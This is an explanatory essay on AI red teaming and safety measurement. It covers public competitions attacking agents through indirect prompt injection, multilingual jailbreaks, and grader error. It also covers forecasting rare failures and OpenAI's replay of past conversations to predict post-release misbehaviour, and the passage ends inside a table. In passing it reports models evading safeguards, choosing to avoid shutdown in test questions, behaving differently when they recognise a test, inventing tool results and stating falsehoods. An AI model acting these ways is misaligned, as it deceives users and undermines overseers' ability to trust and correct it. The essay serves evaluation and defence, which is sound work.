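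Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many prompts similar to the testers' own. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. OpenAI used another GPT-4 program to check whether this language model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it sufficiently. OpenAI could then repeat the check with little effort whenever the system changed.

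Turning the testers' findings into an automated test also narrows what is checked. The test covered only the areas OpenAI selected and prompts resembling those its testers had thought of. It graded the rewritten requests rather than the pictures, so it would miss a harmless-looking request that led to a harmful picture. A good score shows that an old problem has not returned in a form close to the original. The company still needs people to look for new problems.

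Sometimes a finding leads to a different kind of test. GPT-4's testers noticed that it could encode and decode text, which was not harmful in itself. OpenAI then measured whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

### Experts, the public and automated attackers

An organiser needs experts to test specialised subjects. OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve. But experts are expensive, and a small group will miss problems outside its experience. Some experts also have research or business interests that benefit from early access to a model.

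Public exercises bring in many more people. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a competition with $171,800 in prizes from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers set a harmful outcome as the goal in each setting and released new goals in four weekly waves. AI systems judged each submission first, and government experts were available to settle appeals. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

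No developer could hire 2,000 experts for a month, but the search was less varied than the number of participants suggests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results of a follow-up competition with 464 participants. Prizes also affect which attacks participants try. The 2025 organisers rewarded the number and speed of successes as well as the first success against a target, so a participant with a working attack had a reason to reuse it instead of looking for a more unusual one. Because the organisers had fixed the goals, participants could not win anything by finding a harm that the organisers had not thought of.

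Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise that last limit as a concern in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, and found that organisers invite the public to test existing systems but not to help shape those still in development. They still value the events as public education, because people learn how these systems fail.

Programs can attack faster and more cheaply than people. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attacks had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the challenges studied. Automated attacks were generally better on challenges that required systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning.

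In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) accepts that automation wins such contests but argues that it can't replace people, because someone has to write the list of harms that the program searches. A better program searches the same list more thoroughly but doesn't find harms missing from it. He compares this with academic cryptography, whose specialists spent years checking the mathematics of security systems, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures.

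Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, giving an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) 75 harmful requests from a standard English test set, then the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3 percent) in the other languages. The experiment has three weaknesses: a program translated the requests, another program judged the answers, and the 375 requests were the same 75 in five languages, so they are less independent than his statistical test assumes. The results still support the bank's decision to block other languages at launch.

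The experiment also shows how people and programs can divide the work. Gaikwad had to think of testing other languages, but running the test took about two hours on a laptop. The red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* mostly did not yet divide the work this way. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but held back from using the ones available.

### What an empty search is worth

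Suppose the bank had claimed that its agent can't disclose another customer's data. One reproducible disclosure under the conditions in the claim would refute this, however many other attacks had failed. It would also breach the bank's acceptance criterion for data, whereas the criteria for refunds allow a few errors, such as a single wrongly paid refund. The auditor therefore has to check exactly what the bank claimed before deciding that a failure refutes it. An attack that succeeded only because the tester had read the agent's instructions would be outside the bank's threat model, though the bank would be wise to fix the weakness anyway.

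If the testers find no disclosures, the claim gains some support, and the auditor can calculate how much. Suppose the agent has either one serious data flaw or none, and the auditor thinks the two equally likely before testing. Suppose also that if the flaw exists, a skilled tester has a 1 percent chance of finding it in each hour of testing. The bank's scope allows 100 hours on data goals.

| Hours of skilled testing | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Probability that it exists if nobody finds it |
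|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 47 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 27 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 5 percent |

Ten hours of testing without a finding should barely change the auditor's mind, and even after 100 hours, the chance that the flaw exists is still more than one in four. Skill matters as much as time, because testers with a tenth of the chance of finding the flaw each hour would need about ten times as long to provide the same reassurance. Access can matter more than both. Testers who can't upload documents will never find a flaw in the tool that reads them.

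These figures are optimistic because they assume that every hour of testing is equally likely to reveal a flaw. Testers run out of ideas and repeat themselves, so the last hundred hours usually add less than the first hundred. A second team with a different background may add more than giving the first team extra time. The chance of finding a flaw in a given hour is also unknown, but an auditor can estimate it by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the testers find. The estimate applies only to flaws similar to the planted ones.

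Fraudsters will keep searching after the launch. If together they spend 1,000 hours searching at the same rate, they will almost certainly find a flaw that the bank's testers missed. A search that finds nothing is most reassuring when the testers put in more effort than real attackers are likely to, which is rarely possible for a product with millions of users.

The follow-up competition suggests that a search can be far from finished even after many attempts. Participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 settings and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts, whereas the rise should have slowed if participants had been running out of ways to succeed. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates and many successes may have been variations on one idea.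 The total also clearly depended on when the competition stopped, so it is not a count of the flaws in the models.

### What a report should disclose

When a red team reports no serious problems, readers need to know how hard it looked, which depends partly on its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including their length, the harms they named, the time allowed and the rewards offered. The study then tested whether such differences matter by adapting instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, which named different harms at different levels of detail, and giving each version to the same automated attacker.

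Across five target models, attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. The success rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they left it undefined. Each of the five original sets of instructions either had examples or lacked them, so some other difference between the sets might explain these gaps. The evidence about the choice of harm is stronger, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Naming a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as attacking a different model did (1.31).

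They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and that a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the testers' instructions. A single confirmed failure is a failure whatever the instructions were, but if the testers found none, a reader needs the instructions to interpret that result.

The effort spent on red teaming is also hard to report accurately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an exercise against filters meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The researchers estimated the testers' time by dividing the usage logs into blocks and counting the blocks with activity. They chose the block length using the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. Their estimate was 3,241 to 7,417 hours, and they warned that the testers might have overstated their time. Even this careful estimate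 has an upper end more than twice its lower end, so readers should be wary of a round number given without explanation.

A useful report would contain at least the following.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The version tested, the dates, and which safeguards were switched on | To check that the result applies to the released system |
| The testers' number, expertise, languages and ties to the developer | To judge which failures they could recognise and might have reason to overlook |
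| Their access and the information they had about the system | To compare them with the attackers in the threat model |
| Their instructions, or a description of them where publication would be dangerous | To see which harms they looked for |
| Hours and attempts for each goal, how the organiser measured them, and why the search stopped | To judge how much an empty result means |
| The rules for success, duplicates and severity | To understand what the counts refer to |
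| Failures that the developer fixed, failures it left open, and areas where nobody looked | To see the remaining risk |
| The terms of engagement, and whether any redactions affect the conclusions | To know how far the developer limited the testers |

Most developers could provide this information without publishing any attacks. Ahmad and colleagues list several of the items, including the versions tested and the testers' backgrounds, as things a developer might choose to disclose. The last row follows *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which recommends that evaluators explain any limits on their access or independence and state whether redactions are material to their conclusions.

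### Criticisms of the practice

In 2024 Michael Feffer and four co-authors published a survey subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?". According to a later summary by Feffer and colleagues, the survey found that red teaming generally lacked structure and standardisation, and it offered a bank of questions for organisers to answer and document. In 2025 critics developed complaints about standards, the narrow focus on models and the use of red teaming as reassurance.

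#### No agreed standard

Majumdar and colleagues found no consensus on how to scope, structure or assess a red-teaming exercise. There is also no standard way to measure success, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) connects vague use of the term "red teaming" with conflicting views about what anyone can learn from the practice. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red teams usually seem to aim to cover everything that could go wrong, but the field lacks a coherent theory. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

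Practitioners can fairly reply that different systems need different exercises, and Ahmad and colleagues make this point about the choice of version. Several bodies have also published guides, including the Japan AI Safety Institute's official *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points of attack, exploitation, persistence (whether a compromise lasts), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It also emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

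NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, reported that the draft released for public comment in July included a consistent severity scale, several measures for scoring results, and a procedure for turning successful attacks into tests of later versions. The company has reason to praise the manual because it sells AI security products and the draft's appendix featured one of its techniques.

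A common order of work and common measures would make reports easier to read, but they wouldn't make two exercises equally thorough, because two teams could go through the same eight phases with different skills, instructions and amounts of time. Making every team run the same attacks wouldn't help either, since that would turn red teaming into a benchmark. Standard disclosure would be more useful, because readers could see how hard the testers had searched and testers could still follow up surprises.

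#### The model and its setting

Majumdar and colleagues also object that most exercises concentrate on the model and neglect the product, the people who use it and the organisation behind it. They would extend red teaming to seven stages of a system's life, from the original idea to retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Singh and colleagues similarly want red teams to examine the conditions in which a company builds a model and society uses it.

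The complaint about products is becoming less true. OpenAI tests the model's use of tools and the safeguards outside the model, and OWASP's manual covers applications and agents as well as models. The wider complaint still holds, because the eight phases OWASP lists for the manual start from a system that someone has already chosen to build. The bank's testers could follow all eight without asking whether an agent should be able to pay refunds.

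Somebody should ask that question, but it doesn't have to be the red team. Managers and auditors can raise it when they set the scope, long before there is anything to attack. Calling every kind of critical review "red teaming" would also make the term even vaguer.

#### Reassurance for the public

The most damaging accusation is that companies use red teaming to look responsible. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) draws on the idea of security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. On this reading, a company answers each new worry about AI by pointing to its red team, which supports an image of safe innovation that suits both the company and regulators.

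Developers can point to products they changed because of red teaming. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its protections against imitated voices after testing GPT-4o. But OpenAI chose which successes to describe, and a company could fix many small problems while ignoring a large one that would delay a launch. Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming is not a panacea, and that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for what testers discover. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not fix every risk its testers identify, but they call the exercise performative if it has no process for tracking findings, setting priorities and checking repairs.

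AI red teams often lack explicit accountability mechanisms, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. It recommends a practice from cybersecurity, where the testers and the host organisation agree on rules of engagement before they start. These rules cover the scope, the threat model, legal questions and the reports or demonstrations that the testers will deliver. OWASP's manual also supports accountability by ending with remediation, but it is voluntary, so companies don't have to act on findings or publish them.

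Outsiders can best judge whether a red-team exercise was just for show by asking whether any result could have stopped the release. The bank has agreed in advance that its agent will fail the audit if a single data attack succeeds. If its managers launch the agent anyway, the written criterion will at least make it obvious that they overrode the test.

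## Measuring how often a system fails under stated conditions

To learn how often a system fails, rather than whether it can, testers have to fix the conditions, run the system many times and count the failures. The result depends heavily on the conditions they choose, the number of attempts they allow and how accurately they mark the outputs, so two careful teams can publish very different figures for the same system.

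### Ordinary disturbances

Noise is one of many ordinary conditions that can disrupt a system without an attacker. Another is distribution shift, in which the data in use differ from the training data, as when a hospital with mostly elderly patients buys a model trained on younger ones. A dependency, an outside service the system relies on, can also stop responding or start sending dates in a new format.

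Testers usually run the same tasks with and without a disturbance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's success rate under the disturbance by its normal success rate and caps the result at 1. An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks normally and 72 percent when its tools sometimes fail scores 0.9. An agent that drops from 20 percent to 18 percent also scores 0.9, so a buyer needs to see the normal success rate beside the ratio.

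Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks involved browsing the web and handling files. The other set simulated an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the remaining 24. They made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, changed the names and formats that the tools used, and had a language model reword each instruction in five equivalent ways.

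Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, but some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others. A buyer who had seen only the results for tools and formats would have thought the models were about equally robust.

Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle failed tools better than reworded instructions, since a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". One possible explanation is that a failed tool usually returns an error, which prompts the agent to try again, while nothing alerts it to an instruction it has misread. Because disturbances affect a system in different ways, success against one is weak evidence of success against another. For example, an image classifier that has learned to ignore the fine detail added by noise may still depend on the edges that blur destroys.

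Scores near 1 may also mean that the faults were too mild. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the disturbances that agents encounter in practice and used only one scaffold (the software connecting a model to its tools) for each set of tasks.

Some failures under a disturbance would have happened anyway. When the researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions, agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. With such inconsistent agents, testers need several runs in each condition before they can attribute a failure to the disturbance.

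An agent might cope with a failed tool or a changed instruction but not with both at once. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests such combinations by pairing two levels of tool failure, none and 20 percent, with three levels of change to the instructions. The lightest changes are synonyms and new date formats, and the heavier ones include distractions and corrections in the middle of a task. The benchmark also tests different tool faults separately, which matters because a timeout is obvious to an agent while a partial response may look complete. Its main experiment runs 20 tasks twice in each combination, which is enough to detect a large drop in performance but not a small one.

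The same kind of fault can cause failures that need different fixes. Suppose a tool wrongly tells an agent that an item is in stock, and the agent sells it. In one run, the agent later sees the correct stock level and ignores it. In another, the correct level never appears. *SSCBench* (2026) highlights this difference, which testers miss if they record only the fault and the outcome. An engineer would want to fix the first failure by improving the agent's judgement and the second by giving it a way to check stock.

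### What verification adds

Formal verification checks a whole region of inputs instead of a sample. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of one picture in which no pixel changes by more than 1 percent of the brightness range. A program calculates limits on the classifier's outputs across the region. If these limits guarantee that the correct label always scores highest, no change within the region can alter the classifier's answer, even one chosen by an attacker.

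Tilting the picture by a few degrees would take it outside the region, because many pixels would change by more than 1 percent. Each proof also covers only one picture, so testers who want to know how many of their customers' pictures are protected still need to sample. If the program fails to find a proof, the picture may still be safe, because many verification methods use conservative approximations.

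Statistical verification supports a weaker claim than formal proof does, that a condition holds with at least a stated probability. Testers can use it on systems too large for a formal proof, but they must specify how they draw the inputs. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that verification and large-scale testing can both require so much computation that auditors have to settle for less evidence. Auditors therefore benefit from knowing how much evidence a given number of trials provides.

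### What a clean run proves

Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, they set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

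| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0 percent | 29,500 |
| 500 | 0.60 percent | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 percent | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.0010 percent | 10 |

After 500 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, so 500 faultless refund requests would not show that the system meets the bank's criterion of 0.5 percent for wrong payments. A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 0.9 percent.

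The 95 percent confidence level describes the method rather than this system. If the true failure rate were 0.6 percent or more, a test of 500 trials would produce no failures at most one time in 20. How likely the system is to be safe also depends on what the testers knew about it beforehand.

The bound is valid only if the trials are independent. If testers send 50 prompts ten times each, and the system gives much the same answer to each repeat, they have closer to 50 trials than 500, and the bound rises to 5.8 percent. Testers must also draw the prompts from the same mix as real use, keep the system unchanged and recognise every failure. They must report all their trials, because a team that discards any run with a failure and starts again will eventually get a run without one.

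Attackers choose their inputs, which breaks the assumption about the mix. Suppose a chatbot reveals private data whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and one ordinary message in a million contains it. Five hundred random messages will almost certainly produce no failures. The bound of 0.6 percent is correct for ordinary users, whose real failure rate is far lower, but someone who knows the phrase succeeds every time. Attackers also learn from each failed attempt, so their attempts are not independent and their chances can improve.

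### How far a car would have to drive

The same formula shows how quickly testing becomes impractical when failures are rare and serious. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which matches the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

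This is the minimum, because even one death would require more miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Testers could establish the rate of less serious events much sooner. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

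In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor asked why the calculation used only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would already be in widespread use, so most of the evidence would come after the decision to release the cars.

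Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* made a better objection. Developers already have some confidence in a car before they put it on the road, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to that confidence. Safe miles can then support a stronger claim than they could on their own, but only if the earlier confidence was justified. The contributor still thought the simple calculation was worth doing, because people still claim high levels of safety on far too little evidence.

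Chatbots are easier to test in volume than cars. A developer can run many copies at once and produce 300,000 conversations without waiting years. It is harder to make those conversations resemble real use and to find the failures among them.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate can vary greatly depending on whether it measures the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved in at least one attempt. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success each time and the attempts are independent. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. A developer and a critic could therefore truthfully report success rates of 1 percent and 63 percent, respectively, for the same attack on the same system.

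The threat model determines which figure is relevant. If the developer reliably blocks an attacker after three attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding is about 3 percent. If he can open new accounts and continue all week, his chance may be higher than 63 percent.

This conversion is valid only if all the goals are about equally hard. Suppose an attack always achieves one of 100 goals and never achieves the other 99. The success rate per attempt is again 1 percent, but after 100 attempts at every goal, the attack has still achieved only one, so the rate per goal is also 1 percent. Testers should therefore publish results for each goal, or at least the success rate after several different numbers of attempts.

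### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, published in January 2026 by Alexandra Chouldechova and five colleagues, gives two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to. They liken an incoherent comparison to a medical study that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, which would be unfair however many patients it included.

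In a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the newer method had a success rate of 89 percent and the older one 31 percent. The researchers who invented the newer method concluded that it was more effective, but they had given it many more attempts. They collected 392 responses to each harmful request with their own method and used a program to pick the most promising one for scoring, but collected only one response with the older method. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The newer method may still be better, but these two rates aren't enough to establish that.

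Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition could achieve alone. They took 160 requests from another study and, without using any attack method, collected 50 varied responses to each from a smaller Llama 2 model. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88 percent on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an elaborate attack may owe much of its success to the number of attempts. Anyone proposing a new attack should test it against plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

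The study that supplied the 160 requests also had a validity problem. It reported success rates above 80 percent on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which it described as forbidden by OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and judged that only one would clearly break the policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model would therefore have looked less safe for answering the two acceptable requests.

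### Errors in the marking

Few teams can afford to have people read thousands of responses, so they often use another language model as a grader. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. If the attack's true success rate is a, the grader will on average report:

observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

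Rearranging this gives a correction:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. The grader recognises 90 percent of the successes and wrongly marks 10 percent of the failures as successes, so it counts 90 real successes and 90 false ones, and the reported success rate is 18 percent. The correction gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true rate. A grader that sounds fairly accurate nearly doubled the result because failed attacks were nine times as common as successful ones, which left many more chances for false positives.

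The correction depends on accurate error rates, which testers usually estimate by having people grade a sample of the same responses. If people checked 100 failed attacks and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 10, its real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. At 5 percent, the corrected success rate would be about 15 percent, and at 18 percent it would be zero. An observed rate below the false-positive rate would give a negative corrected rate, a sign that chance or a bad estimate of the error rates has affected the result. When true successes are rare, spending money on checking the grader may improve the result more than spending it on extra attempts.

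A grader's errors can also differ between two systems and distort the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate, 50 percent, and the grader is 80 percent accurate on both. On the first system, it recognises 76 percent of successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46 percent. On the second, those figures are 90 and 30 percent, so it reports 60 percent. Applying the correction separately to each system gives 50 percent for both. In practice, other researchers noticed that their graders often mistook a safe behaviour of the model Claude 2.1 for a harmful one and rarely made such errors with other models.

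The correction applies to one response per goal. If a grader examines hundreds of responses per goal and one flagged response counts as success, the chance of a false report grows with each response, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. Even if every attack failed, a grader with a 1 percent false-positive rate and independent errors would report success on 98 percent of goals after 392 responses to each. Tests that allow many attempts therefore need a much more accurate grader, or a person to confirm each reported success.

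The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a statistical framework for checking such graders while answering a study's main question. Testers can prevent some errors with clear marking rules. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend judging how harmful a request is before reading the response. Otherwise, the same request looks innocent if the answer is harmless and malicious if the answer is dangerous. All three write for Scale, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and government bodies.

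In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 requests connected with cyberattacks to six models and had a language model grade the answers. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave a forbidden answer to 44 percent of the requests. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent. With this many requests, the 44 percent figure has a sampling error of only about 2 percentage points either way. Grader error could hardly explain the gap between 44 percent and 1 percent unless the grader was far less accurate on the open-weight model. But a false-positive rate of 1 percent would be enough to account for the whole score of either of the best two. Each test was a single request and answer, so the results don't measure what someone would achieve by rephrasing a request for an hour.

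### Forecasting rare failures

A popular chatbot may answer billions of requests a day, far more than anyone can test in advance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test by measuring how close the system came to them. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

Each request has some probability, possibly tiny, of producing a harmful response. A thousand requests that produced nothing harmful in testing will therefore still differ in how likely they are to do so. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the same request, or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.

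The method extrapolates from how the risk posed by the worst request grows with the number of requests. Suppose that the worst request in 100 has a one in 100 million (10^−8) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. A tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a 10^−2 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 10^−1 chance, or one in ten. A test that sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers, so it would not have revealed this risk.

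In practice the exponent doesn't always halve, so Jones and colleagues estimate the pattern from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. They plot −log(−log p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer, against the logarithm of the number of requests. Based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, they expect a roughly straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of requests.

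The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model too early.

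Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out all the other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with complete sampled answers, 75 percent of forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Other forecasts covered how often a model would choose an undesirable action, such as avoiding being switched off, in multiple-choice questions, but a model may behave differently when it has to act for itself.

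The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, but going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold increase. They also depend on future requests coming from the same mix as the test requests. Jones and colleagues say attackers may adapt to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. A developer could repeat the forecast with fresh requests after release, which would help with gradual changes in use but not with a new kind of attack.

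### Deciding when to stop testing

Testers often run every item in a test the same number of times, although some results become clear after a few trials and others need hundreds. AISI's free tool, optstop, determines during the test when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. As results arrive, the tool calculates a credible interval for each item and each group of items. This is a range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97 percent by default), given the data and some starting assumptions. The tool stops when the interval is narrower than the testers require or when further trials barely narrow it. According to AISI's post *Optimal stopping*, a group that meets neither condition runs to its full planned length.

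Pilditch, who works at AISI, ran nine tests of about 2,000 trials each and calculated where optstop would have stopped them. It would have cut between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. Stopping early would have changed the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The savings were large partly because the tests repeated each item ten times, and AISI acknowledges that a plan with fewer trials to begin with would save less.

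Early stopping is most dangerous when failures are rare, because a short run without failures can look conclusive. The optstop tool was built to measure success at tasks, so testers looking for rare failures have to count each failure as a success. When the estimated rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. None of the nine tests triggered this safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5 percent, so Pilditch examined it in a separate analysis. With the limit of 5 percentage points used in the nine tests, the interval would have to shrink to 1 point before testing could stop. That is much too wide to support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, for which the rule of three requires about 30,000 trials without a failure.

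Testers also have to choose the stopping rule before they see the results. A team that stops as soon as the measured failure rate falls below its acceptance criterion will approve too many systems, because the rate fluctuates and will sometimes fall below the criterion by chance. Stopping when the interval around the rate is narrow enough largely avoids this, since the decision doesn't depend on whether the system is passing. The team can then use the computing time saved by running fewer trials to let agents work longer on each task. AISI has found that tests with fixed computing budgets can underestimate what agents, especially newer ones, can do.

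## Replaying past conversations to predict behaviour after release

The accuracy of a forecast of how often a model will fail is limited by the requests used to make it. A developer with an earlier model in use has a huge supply of real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses an unreleased model to replay old conversations, and compares the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

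### From an old conversation to a forecast

For example, a user might ask an older version of ChatGPT for help with a holiday budget, get an answer, and then ask it to look up an exchange rate. Software removes account identifiers and personal details from the conversation. The researchers delete the older model's reply to the exchange-rate request and everything after it. They give the rest to the candidate model, which OpenAI is considering releasing, and the candidate writes a new reply.

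Replaying a large random sample of past conversations gives a mix of requests that roughly matches real use. The real openings of these conversations also give the model few clues that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write grading instructions for each kind on it, which they may not change afterwards. If the grader flags 20 hateful replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 10 in 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

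The main study covered ChatGPT and the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

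### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000, an error of that size means a real rate of 6.7 or 15 in 100,000. Because 1.5 is the median, about half the forecasts were further off, so an auditor who treated 6.7 to 15 as a 95 percent confidence range would be far too confident.

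The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. The rates in this selection are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
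| Encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

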